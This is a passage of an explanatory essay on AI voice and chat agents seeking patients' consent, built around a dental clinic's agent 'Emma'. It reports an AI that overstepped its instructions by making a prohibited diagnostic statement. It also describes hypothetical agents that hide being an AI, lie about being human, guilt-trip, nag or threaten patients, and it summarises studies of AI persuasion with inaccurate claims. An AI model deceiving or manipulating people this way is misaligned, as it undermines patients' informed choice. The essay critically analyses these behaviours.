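An agent's answers may also depend on how the patient asks. A patient who says "This is safe, right?" should hear about the same risks as one who says "Isn't this dangerous?" In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked pairs of questions about them, one worded positively and one negatively. The two answers agreed about what the evidence showed in 72.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 76.2 per cent when the researchers asked the positive question twice.

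So the wording made a difference, but most of the inconsistency occurred without it. Some of these disagreements may be mild, because the researchers counted "uncertain" as a separate conclusion. The effect of wording grew in longer conversations where the simulated patient kept pressing the same view. This matters for consent because a patient who has nearly decided will tend to ask leading questions.

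### Asking people to say it back

Doctors and nurses often check understanding by teach-back, which means asking the person to explain in their own words what they were told. If the person gets something wrong or leaves something out, the clinician explains it differently and asks again. A good teach-back question is open, such as "Who will get the recording, and what will they do with it?", so that the person has to state the facts rather than just say yes to "Do you understand?"

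An AI agent could run a teach-back as follows. Before any calls, the clinic lists the facts that a patient must understand for each request. For the training request, these might be that a separate company gets the recording, that it will use her voice to train its models, and that she can refuse and keep her appointment. The agent explains the request, asks its open question and compares her answer with each fact. If she says, "The clinic keeps it to check on the receptionists," she has contradicted one fact and left out two. The agent corrects the mistake, explains the missing facts and asks her to put everything in her own words again. It asks for her consent only after she has explained all three facts correctly.

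The marking is the difficult part, because a model has to notice what the patient didn't say. Fox, Markham and colleagues studied a similar problem in clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They took accurate notes of consultations, made flawed copies and tested whether language models rated the flawed copies lower. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 across eight versions of the test for copies with something added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for copies with a fact removed.

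The models did better when they first listed the facts and then checked for each one. Even so, the more sensitive of the two methods that did this flagged only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the complete ones. Marking a teach-back should be easier, because the answer is short and the clinic has already written the list of facts. But the result is a good reason not to just ask a model whether the patient seems to have understood.

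Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people hear the clinic's explanation and 200 misunderstand it. The check stops 80 per cent of those 200 and wrongly stops 10 per cent of the other 800.

| | Misunderstand | Understand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the check | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Passed by the check | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Among the people whom the agent asks for consent, the check reduces the share who misunderstand from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent (40 of the 760 who pass). However, 80 people who already understood have to hear another explanation.

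These figures depend heavily on how many misunderstandings the check catches. If it did only as well as Fox and colleagues' more sensitive method did on omissions, it would stop about 37 per cent of those who misunderstand and 6 per cent of the rest. Of the 878 people who passed, 126 (about 14 per cent) would still misunderstand.

A second attempt helps only if the second explanation improves people's understanding. Suppose all 240 people who were stopped try again, but the new explanation teaches them nothing and the check is as accurate as before. Another 32 people who misunderstand will pass by luck, along with 72 who understand, and the share of passes that are mistaken will rise from about 5 to about 8 per cent.

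A weakness of the genomics quiz is that someone could pass by remembering what they had just read. When a person gets a multiple-choice question wrong, the chatbot explains the correct answer, then asks the same question again at the end of the quiz. Savage and colleagues call this explanation "teach-back". *Kauro, a graph-based chatbot for high-fidelity information transmission conversations* describes a later chatbot with a similar quiz. It accepts consent only when all ten answers are right, but this doesn't help much if people can learn the answers from the quiz itself.

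An agent could make parroting harder by changing the question, for instance by asking what the patient would do if she changed her mind about the recording. It might also write the questions itself. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote quiz questions from cancer-trial consent forms, and these agreed with human annotations more than 85 per cent of the time. But the model made mistakes when it went beyond the forms, so someone at the clinic should check the questions before patients hear them.

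### What an assessor of capacity looks for

Passing a teach-back doesn't show that a person has capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate their decision. Assessors must start by presuming capacity, and they may not treat someone as incapable merely because the decision is unwise.

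The American researchers Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso proposed a similar list in 1988, but they also included appreciation, meaning that the patient grasps how the information applies to her own situation. A patient with a delusion might explain correctly that an untreated tooth infection can spread, but say that hers can't because her blood is protected. She would pass a teach-back about infections, but an assessor would discover the problem by asking what she thinks will happen to her if the dentist does nothing.

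An AI agent could ask that question too, but a human assessor also has evidence beyond the answers. She can see that a patient is drowsy, keeps losing track of the conversation or looks at a spouse before each reply. She may know that the patient was sharper yesterday, and she can come back in the morning. A text agent can't tell who is typing, and a phone agent does little better if it works from a transcript. Allen and colleagues (2024) mention software that reads emotions from faces, but they doubt that it would fully solve the problem.

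An agent can miss a lot when a patient is distressed. Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, tested a voice agent with 55 older patients in an American emergency department. The agent asked what mattered to them in their care, but did not seek consent to treatment. Forty-nine patients finished the conversation, and on average they felt almost as well understood by the agent as by their doctors. But when some seriously ill patients became tearful, the agent said things like "I completely understand", which clinicians learn to avoid. It also once made a diagnostic statement, which its instructions prohibited. A clinician would usually pause to check whether a crying patient is able to decide, even though the patient may be perfectly able to.

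Dementia is a harder case, partly because some people with dementia remain fluent and agreeable in short conversations after they have lost the ability to weigh a decision. Others can still make the decision at hand, especially at a good time of day, so an agent shouldn't assume from the diagnosis alone that a person lacks capacity. There is little evidence about how well agents would handle this. Rahman and colleagues admitted only patients who had the capacity to consent, the Berlin study excluded people too cognitively impaired to give informed consent, and Allen and colleagues (2024) explicitly set the issue aside. These choices were reasonable for early research, but good results in such studies are almost no evidence that an agent can recognise incapacity.

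An agent may not realize that it is talking to a child, since a fourteen-year-old can sound like an adult on the phone. In England, a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough maturity and intelligence to understand fully what it involves. This test comes from the *Gillick* case (1985) and requires someone to assess the individual child. US federal research rules generally require a parent's permission and also the child's own agreement, known as assent, if the child is capable of giving it. Failing to object does not count as assent. Savage and colleagues' chatbot let parents consent for their children, but staff talked with children aged 7 to 17 to seek their assent.

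A capable person can seem incapable when assessed in a second language. If the dental patient thinks in Portuguese, a teach-back in English tests her English as well as her understanding, and she may fail because she can't find the words. An AI agent has an advantage over a clinic with no interpreter, because it can often explain and listen in her language. The clinic should still test the agent separately in each language, because one study in the systematic review found that the quality of chatbots' answers to the same urology questions differed between English and Spanish.

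### The American rules for research

US rules require researchers to make consent information understandable, but they do not require anyone to test whether a participant has understood it. The main provision, 45 CFR 46.116, covers most research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund. Consent must begin with "a concise and focused presentation of the key information" most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part. Researchers must organise this part so that it is easier to understand. The rest must give enough detail and help people understand those reasons, not merely list isolated facts.

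The regulation also requires language the person can understand, the information a reasonable person would want, and an opportunity to discuss it. An agent that opens with the main points and then takes questions fits these requirements better than a twelve-page form. The regulation doesn't specify whether the discussion has to be with a human.

Approval is a bigger obstacle. An institutional review board, the committee that oversees such research, normally approves consent materials in advance. Savage and colleagues could show their board every sentence the chatbot would use, and they offered the quiz as a replacement for a staff member's judgement that a participant was properly informed. Allen and colleagues (2024) point out that no board can approve sentences a language model hasn't composed yet, and think most countries would have to change their laws. But boards don't usually review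 what researchers say in consent conversations, so they might be more willing to accept a model that takes over the conversation and leaves the approved information sheet as it is.

None of this binds the dental clinic, which is treating a patient and not doing federally funded research. The clinic could still start with the key information, which for the training request means naming the vendor in the first sentence.

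### When a human should take over

The genomics chatbot alerted staff when a user asked to speak to someone, or failed the same quiz question twice. Two people did fail twice, and a member of the team contacted the user or legal guardian in each case. An agent that composes its own explanations needs more triggers than this. It should hand over the conversation if:

- the person contradicts herself about what she wants, forgets what she has just heard or seems not to believe that it applies to her;
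- she is distressed, or sounds ill or sedated;
- she may be a child, or somebody else seems to be answering for her;
- she asks something that the approved material doesn't answer.

To follow these rules, the agent only has to notice grounds for doubt, without diagnosing anything. Fairly frequent false alarms are acceptable because an unnecessary handover takes only a few minutes of someone's time. While the agent waits for the handover, it should not act on a yes the person gave earlier in the call.

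But somebody has to be available to take over. In Savage and colleagues' study, 37 per cent of the chatbot's users completed the process outside 9 am to 7 pm on weekdays, which was much of its appeal. If the dental agent has doubts about a patient at ten at night, it can treat the recording and the training as refused, since she loses nothing by that. But a person from the clinic needs to ring her in the morning about the filling, because a refusal she didn't intend could leave her with an untreated tooth.

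## Must people agree to a call from an AI and be told that it is one?

In the United States, the clinic often needs the patient's consent before the dental agent calls her. Whether the agent must tell her that it is an AI depends on where she lives. Disclosure laws leave open whether consent she gives during the call is valid if she thought she was talking to a person.

### Permission to ring

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) prohibits using an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call a mobile phone without the prior express consent of the person called. The law makes exceptions for emergencies and for calls exempted by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks.

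In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used AI to imitate President Joe Biden's voice. It suggested that they skip the presidential primary and save their votes for the general election, as Swenson (2026) recalls in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*. The following month, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act, so AI agents that call people now fall under a consent rule that Congress wrote with recorded messages in mind.

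The Act covers calls that use an autodialer or an artificial voice, so a clinic's AI agent needs consent or an exemption even to call a single patient about a tooth. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order, likewise counts any call made with an artificial voice as a robocall. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) suggests that a scam call in a cloned voice is not legally a robocall unless the scammer also uses an autodialer, but the Act requires only one of the two.

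Where the rule applies, then, an AI agent cannot lawfully call someone to get the consent that the call itself required. If the patient answers and says she doesn't mind talking to an AI, she may have given permission for the next call, but the clinic broke the law when the agent dialled. The clinic has to ask her in some other way, such as on a registration form or through a receptionist who rings her, or wait for her to ring the clinic. The FCC explained in a 2024 proposal in the Federal Register that the Act does not cover technology that answers incoming calls, so an agent that picks up the clinic's phone can ask whether it may ring her in future.

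The clinic will probably reply that she has already consented. Since 1992 the FCC has treated people who knowingly give out their phone number as having agreed to calls on it, unless they say otherwise. In 2015 it confirmed that a patient who gives her number to a healthcare provider has consented to healthcare calls, within the scope for which she gave it. This is effective consent in Beauchamp and Faden's sense, but it may be little more than that. A patient who wrote her number on a form in 2019 was probably picturing a receptionist, or at most a recording that read out her appointment time, and can hardly have pictured a machine that would ask her for things. Her consent is least likely to cover the request to train the vendor's models, because that has nothing to do with her care.

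The FCC does not require consent for some healthcare calls to mobile phones, including appointment reminders and instructions before an operation. Exempt calls should generally last no more than a minute and may not deal with billing. The agent could use this exemption to remind the patient about Tuesday's filling, but not to ask whether it may charge her card $240.

If the agent also offers her teeth whitening, the call becomes marketing and the clinic needs prior express written consent. She must have signed an agreement that gives her number and clearly authorises advertising calls in an artificial or prerecorded voice. The agreement must also include a notice that she doesn't have to sign it to buy anything. The FCC accepts electronic signatures and has said that these can include a key press or a voice recording.

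A person who receives a call that breaks these rules can sue for $500 per call, and a court can triple this if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action in a Texas federal court. The plaintiff alleges that a Michigan-based law firm and two affiliates broke federal and Texas law by using AI-generated telemarketing calls to find clients.

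### Two challenges to the consent rule

The FCC's ruling on AI voices carries less weight in court than when the agency issued it, because of *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute about unsolicited fax advertising. NCLC's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments 2024-2025* describes the question as whether federal trial courts must accept the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA when one private party sues another. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that they need not, and that they must interpret the Act themselves while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

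If a patient sues a clinic, the clinic can now argue that the FCC was wrong about AI. It might claim that Congress was worried about one-way messages, and that an agent that listens and replies is different. This argument looks weak, because a synthetic voice is artificial in any ordinary sense of the word and the Act contains no exception for voices that converse. The written-consent rule for marketing is easier to challenge, because the Act requires only "prior express consent" and the FCC added the requirement of writing. The decision can also hurt callers, since a patient may now dispute the FCC's view that she consented by giving out her number.

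The other challenge came from Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group. In August 2026 it asked the FCC to let callers make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial voice without prior consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) confirms that the request covers AI-generated voices. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions the group offered. Callers would ring the same line at most three times in 30 days, provide an automated way to opt out, and keep a do-not-call list.

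Club for Growth argues that the current rules chill political speech, and that the FCC already exempts calls about package deliveries. It also says that AI would let campaigns reach voters in more languages. But Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that campaigns would use the technology to deceive voters, at a time when the harm would be greatest. EPIC, a privacy group, points out that an unwanted political call is no less of an interruption than any other unwanted call.

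The petition was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, and EPIC mentioned no ruling when it described its objections ten days later. If the FCC grants it, voters will no longer have the right to be asked before they are called, though they will gain a right to opt out afterwards. An opt-out helps someone who wants no more calls, but it doesn't show that she agreed to the first one.

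### Who has to say that it is an AI

Under the FCC's rules, a caller who uses an artificial voice must identify itself at the start of the message and give a contact number. It does not have to say that the voice is artificial. The rules would allow an AI agent to open with "Hello, this is Emma from Park Street Dental," even though Emma is not a real person, as long as the agent also gave the number.

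In 2024, the FCC proposed that callers seeking consent to artificial-voice calls tell people that these might include AI-generated calls. The agent would also have to disclose the use of AI at the start of each call. The FCC asked whether consent that people had already given should remain valid, since large companies rely on it for a great many calls every day. It also asked whether a separate consent for AI calls might confuse people.

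Consumer groups split over the plan. Consumer Reports and AARP, which represents older Americans, supported it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. AARP thought a disclosure would put people on their guard against fraud. EPIC and two other groups argued that many calls using generative AI did not need additional explicit consent.

The proposal does not appear to have become a rule. The Congressional Research Service reviewed federal robocall law in May 2026 and mentioned no duty to disclose AI. It described a pending bill, the QUIET Act, that would require disclosure in robocalls that use AI to emulate a human being.

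Several states have gone further, but their laws apply in different circumstances. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. The law therefore covers only intentional deception, and because it is limited to online use, it may not cover an ordinary phone call. Since 2025, California has also required certain automated calls to include a disclosure if a prerecorded message uses an AI-generated voice. It is unclear how this requirement applies to an agent that composes its sentences during the call.

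Since January 2025, another California law has required clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information to say so and explain how to reach a human. In a spoken conversation, they must say so at both the beginning and the end. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, and so are messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. If the law covers the dental clinic, its agent could book the filling without a disclosure but would need one to discuss the decay in the patient's tooth.

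In Utah, a business generally has to tell a customer that she is talking to an AI only if she clearly asks. People in licensed occupations, such as dentists, must also disclose it at the start of high-risk interactions, for example when an AI collects health information and gives personalised medical advice. The general rule helps people who already suspect they are talking to an AI, but not a patient who is sure she is talking to a human receptionist, because she has no reason to ask.

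Maine's law, which took effect in September 2025, deals with this problem better. If a business uses a chatbot in trade with consumers, and a reasonable consumer could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, the business must tell consumers clearly that it isn't. The law covers speech as well as text, and it applies even if the customer doesn't ask and no one can prove that the business meant to deceive her. If the clinic were in Maine, Emma would have to say that she is an AI.

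Since January 2026, Texas law has required healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in connection with treatment. Except in an emergency, they must do so by the day they first provide the treatment, which may be after the patient has agreed to it. For example, a patient could agree to a filling on a call on Monday, learn in the waiting room on Thursday that the caller was an AI, and have the filling minutes later. She could still leave, but having taken the morning off work might make her reluctant to.

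The European Union has the broadest of these rules. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious in the circumstances to someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. People must receive this information clearly, and no later than the first interaction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving some developers more time to mark AI-generated content, but it did not propose delaying the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or voice agent. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

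The exception for obvious cases will matter less as AI voices become more lifelike. People can usually recognize a flat, halting voice as artificial, but a clinic that pays extra for a voice that breathes and says "um" can't easily claim that patients will know it is an AI. The duty also falls on the provider of the system, which in the dental case is normally the vendor. A clinic that edits a built-in disclosure out of the agent's script would be undoing what the vendor was obliged to do.

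### Does a yes survive the deception?

Breaking a disclosure law does not automatically make a consent invalid. Maine can penalise the clinic for presenting Emma as a human even if the patient's consent to the filling was valid. And a clinic in a state with no disclosure law might follow every rule and still lack valid consent.

Suppose the agent calls itself Emma and the patient takes it for a receptionist. It hasn't said anything false about being human, although the clinic chose the name and the voice. Now suppose the patient asks, "Are you a real person?" and the agent says yes. Lying is plainly worse than staying silent, but it is less clear that the lie changes whether she consented.

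In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Dougherty defends the strict view that someone deceived about a deal-breaker has not validly consented to sex. A deal-breaker is a feature of an encounter that makes a person unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead with it. Dougherty reasons that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and nobody intends to permit a kind of encounter they are unwilling to have. The argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to sex, so it should apply to phone calls and dental fillings too.

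To use this test, the clinic has to ask exactly what the patient was unwilling to permit. Many people who dislike talking to machines would still want a filling from a human dentist, so for them the AI is a deal-breaker for the conversation but not for the treatment. A patient might also be happy for the practice to keep a recording of her conversation with Emma to teach new receptionists, but unwilling to help build the software that replaced them. If the agent lets her believe that Emma is human and that "training" means training staff, she has not consented to the vendor training its software on her voice.

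Dougherty's reasoning seems to make silence as damaging to consent as a lie, because the patient is unwilling in either case and only the clinic's blame differs. One objection is that this makes consent too easy to invalidate. A patient might refuse to book with anyone who supported a rival football team, but it is hard to believe that a receptionist who lied about football would turn the filling into an assault. Dougherty would answer that each person decides which features matter to her. Whether or not that answer succeeds in general, the objection has less force against disclosing AI. Nobody can anticipate every patient's views on football, but the clinic knows that many people care whether they are talking to a machine, and it can tell them in one short sentence.

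The law has traditionally been more forgiving. Deception about the act itself defeats consent, but deception about the reasons for agreeing to it often doesn't. In the English case *R v Richardson* (1998), a dentist went on treating patients after the General Dental Council had suspended her. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions for assault because the patients knew who she was and what treatment she was giving them, and it held that a person's identity does not include her qualifications. The court thought her conduct reprehensible and suggested that the patients might have a civil claim.

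Two years later, in *R v Tabassum*, the same court upheld the convictions of a man without medical qualifications who had examined women's breasts, supposedly to help prepare software about breast cancer. The court reasoned that the women had agreed to touching for a medical purpose, and that he had not touched them for one. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, which suggests that the line between an act and the reasons for it is less clear than it sounds.

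If an English court followed *Richardson*, a false claim that Emma is human would probably not make the filling a crime, because the lie is about who is asking and the patient knows what will happen to her tooth. A lie about who receives the recording is more likely to invalidate her consent, because it is about what she is permitting. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which many US courts follow, also covers some cases of silence. Consent is ineffective if the person is substantially mistaken about the nature of the invasion of her interests or the extent of the expected harm, and the other party knew of the mistake or caused it by misrepresentation. Under that test, the clinic could lose its permission for the training if it realised that patients misunderstood the word and did not correct them.

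Ordinary people seem to be even more forgiving of deception. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers asked laypeople about more than two dozen scenarios in which someone was deceived into agreeing to something, including surgery, medical research, police searches, contracts and sex. Most participants thought that the deceived person had still consented. Sommers suggests that this everyday idea of consent may help explain why courts have been reluctant to treat lies as invalidating consent.

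By this standard, the dental patient probably consented to all three requests, whatever she believed about Emma. That is a weak defense of the clinic, because we can say that she consented and still think that she was badly treated and that the deceiver shouldn't get to rely on her agreement. The finding describes how people use the word, and it may well predict what a jury would say. But the patient is asked so that she can decide for herself, and an agent that hides a fact because she might refuse is trying to take that decision away from her.

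Judging each request separately gives the most plausible result. The patient's consent to the filling is usually still valid if the agent described the treatment and the price correctly. Her permission for training is seriously in doubt if she thought she was helping human staff. Her consent to the recording falls between the two and depends on whether she would have minded a machine listening.

### What people do when the agent tells them

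The best-known experiment on whether people mind being called by an AI is from 2019. Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from either human workers or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not say that it was one, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent.

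A fall like this is evidence that knowing the caller was an AI mattered to people's decisions. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people buy when the agent doesn't say it is an AI, and 20 out of another 1,000 buy when it does. Since the researchers divided people at random, the two groups should be alike, so at least 80 of the 100 people who bought without being told would have refused if they had known. The number may be higher if the disclosure also attracted a few buyers who would otherwise have refused.

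Even so, people may not have objected to buying from an AI. Someone who hears "I am an AI" in the first sentence may hang up before learning what is on offer. She has refused the conversation, but she might have bought the same product on a website run entirely by software. Luo and colleagues found that fewer sales were lost when the disclosure came later in the call, which fits this explanation. But by then people have spent several minutes being persuaded, so a higher rate of agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people were better informed when they agreed.

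Prejudice may also explain some of the fall. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it sold as well as good human staff. Luo and colleagues took this as a bias against machines. That inference is a little hasty, because an agent can be excellent at selling loans and poor at explaining them. Rubin and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence from nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which they attributed AI-written replies about people's emotional troubles either to a human or to an AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them.

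The label alone produced this difference, but the difference may not reflect prejudice. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People may reasonably value "I'm so sorry" less when it comes from an AI that doesn't feel sorry. That doesn't give them a reason to distrust an AI that tells them the price of a filling.

Later experiments suggest that disclosure doesn't always put people off. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that the writer was an AI, told others that it was a human expert, and didn't tell the rest who wrote the arguments. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. But reading an argument requires very little of the reader, and nobody had to give permission for anything.

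Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a more consequential conversation, the job interview. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Of those given a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI. Only about 5 per cent of those assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it. The applicants wanted a job, which gave them a reason to stay on the line that people receiving a sales call don't have. Still, the preference for the AI among applicants given a choice counts against treating the 2019 result as proof that people will not deal with a machine.

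People's reactions vary with what the agent is asking for, and none of these experiments concerned consent to treatment, recording or training. Even if the dental clinic could show that its patients' objections were pure prejudice, this would not settle whether it must tell them. Under the reasonable-person test from *Canterbury*, an irrational dislike of machines might not make it material that the caller is an AI, but under *Montgomery* it would be material if the clinic knew that the patient had that dislike. On Dougherty's view, a refusal made for a bad reason still counts. A patient who rejects a foreign-trained doctor out of xenophobia insults the doctor, but she is still entitled to decide who treats her. The clinic has even less reason to override a patient who refuses an AI agent, because her refusal doesn't insult a doctor.

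The clinic could find out what its own patients think of AI calls, without deceiving any of them, by adding a question to the registration form: "May our AI assistant ring you about your appointments and treatment?" A patient who ticks yes has given much better permission to call than one who only gave her phone number in 2019, and she knows before any call that Emma is an AI.

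## When does persuasion by an AI make consent invalid?

Emma may still persuade a patient who knows that Emma is an AI and has heard an accurate account of what the clinic wants. The patient's consent is often still valid. For example, a dentist who persuades a nervous patient to have an infected tooth treated has helped her, and she has still consented. But some ways of getting a patient to agree take the decision away from her.

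### Reasons, guilt, nagging and threats

Suppose the patient tells the agent that she would rather not let the vendor train its models on her voice. The agent might reply in four ways.

| Kind of influence | What the agent might say |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | "The vendor deletes each recording after thirty days. Does that make a difference to you?" |
| Manipulation | "Oh. I was really hoping you'd help me get better at my job." |
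| Pressure | "I understand. Can I just ask you once more before we go on?" |
| Coercion | "Then I'm afraid I'll have to give your Tuesday appointment to someone else." |

The first reply, if it is true, gives her a reason and leaves her to weigh it. The second plays on her sympathy for a disappointment that nobody feels. The third adds no reason and makes refusing more tedious. The fourth threatens to take away something she already has. An offer, such as $20 off the filling in return for the recording, is different because a patient who refuses it is no worse off than before.

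Faden and Beauchamp hold that rational persuasion never undermines autonomous choice and that coercion always does. Manipulation falls between the two, because some of it is easy to resist and some is nearly as controlling as a threat. So to decide whether an agent's manipulation made consent invalid, we need to know how hard it was for this patient to resist.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can be judged against standards. Beliefs should fit the evidence, fear should fit the danger, and guilt should follow from having done something wrong. Manipulating someone means trying to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from these standards as the manipulator understands them. The agent's remark that it hopes to get better at its job fits this account, since it invites the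 person to feel guilty about a refusal that wrongs nobody.

*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, instead defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions without her realising it. On this account, a blatant guilt trip may not be manipulation, because the patient can see what the agent is doing. But suppose the clinic's software has found that patients argue less at nine in the evening, and schedules its calls for then. Noggle's account has trouble with this case, because nobody has given the patient a false belief or an unfitting emotion. The hidden-influence account easily explains what is wrong, because the timing exploits a weakness in the patient's decision-making without her knowledge.

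Either kind of influence could make consent invalid, so we don't need to choose between the accounts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a taxonomy based on how hidden the influence is, which vulnerabilities it exploits and whether it is tailored to the individual, without requiring all three.

Noggle's account is also hard to apply to software, because it depends on what the manipulator is trying to do. An agent may have learnt to make patients feel guilty without anyone at the clinic intending it. That lack of intent affects whom we should blame, but it matters much less to whether a patient's consent is valid, because guilt influences her in the same way whether or not anyone intended it.

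### What the law calls undue influence

Courts have developed a related idea, undue influence, mainly for contracts and gifts. In England, the House of Lords described two forms of it in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). One is overt improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other is taking unfair advantage of a relationship in which another person trusts or depends on you. In the United States, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of a person who is under the persuader's domination, or who is justified by their relationship in assuming that the persuader won't act against her welfare. In both countries, the victim can ask a court to undo the transaction.

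A dental clinic has a relationship with its patients, unlike a stranger who calls people to sell phone contracts. When an AI agent calls in the clinic's name, the patient is therefore likely to assume that the agent's suggestions are for her benefit, even when the request comes from the vendor.

The California Court of Appeal gave a useful list of warning signs in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). It said that unfair persuasion usually combines several features: an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, heavy emphasis on the dangers of delay, several persuaders against one person, and no opportunity to get independent advice. Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on criminal charges that were later dismissed. He had gone about forty hours without sleep when two school officials came to his apartment and persuaded him to resign. By his account, they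 told him that he had no time to consult a lawyer and that they would publicise the charges if he refused. The court let him pursue his claim to undo the resignation.

An AI agent could do most of this without anybody noticing. It can call at an odd hour, tell the patient that the price expires when the call ends, and keep talking for as long as she stays on the line.

English courts have considered a similar question in medical cases. In *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman who had been in a car accident refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that doctors could lawfully give her blood. Lord Donaldson said that people may advise and persuade a patient, even strongly, as long as she still decides for herself. The court should ask whether she means what she says or is only saying it "for a quiet life". It should also consider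 how tired or ill she was and how close she was to the persuader. The case was about a refusal, but the same test applies naturally to consent. A patient who agrees to the training when asked a third time, so that she can get back to her dinner, may well be agreeing for a quiet life.

### How far a conversation with an AI moves people

Researchers have measured AI's persuasiveness mostly on political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They moved people 8.3 points further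 than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Another of the experiments measured donations of real money. People talked either to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

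The AI seems to have won mainly by volume. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than the best debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which makes it harder to defend the AI's method as persuading people with facts. People were also almost no more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false, and they couldn't have checked 37 claims in a fourteen-minute chat. The *Montgomery* judges objected to doctors who bombard patients with technical information, and a chatbot can produce far more of it than a doctor can.

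A phone agent has to talk at roughly human speed, so it may lose much of this advantage, but it can still persuade. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that GPT-5 also shifted people's beliefs in spoken conversations, although only 24 people took part in that condition and they could read a transcript as well. When the researchers tracked beliefs after each message, about half of the participants barely changed their beliefs, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted.

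The AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked people about the same policies again, typically ten months later. A temporary change of opinion does little lasting damage, but a person's consent stays in the clinic's log after the effect of the AI's arguments has faded.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for right answers in a ten-question quiz (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*). A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, chatted with them and argued for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. People chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for the humans. The difference was larger when the persuader argued for the wrong answer, which people chose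 45.7 per cent of the time with Claude and 35.4 per cent with the humans. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the humans did not. That suggests some people learnt from repeated chats to distrust Claude, which a patient who gets a single call can't do.

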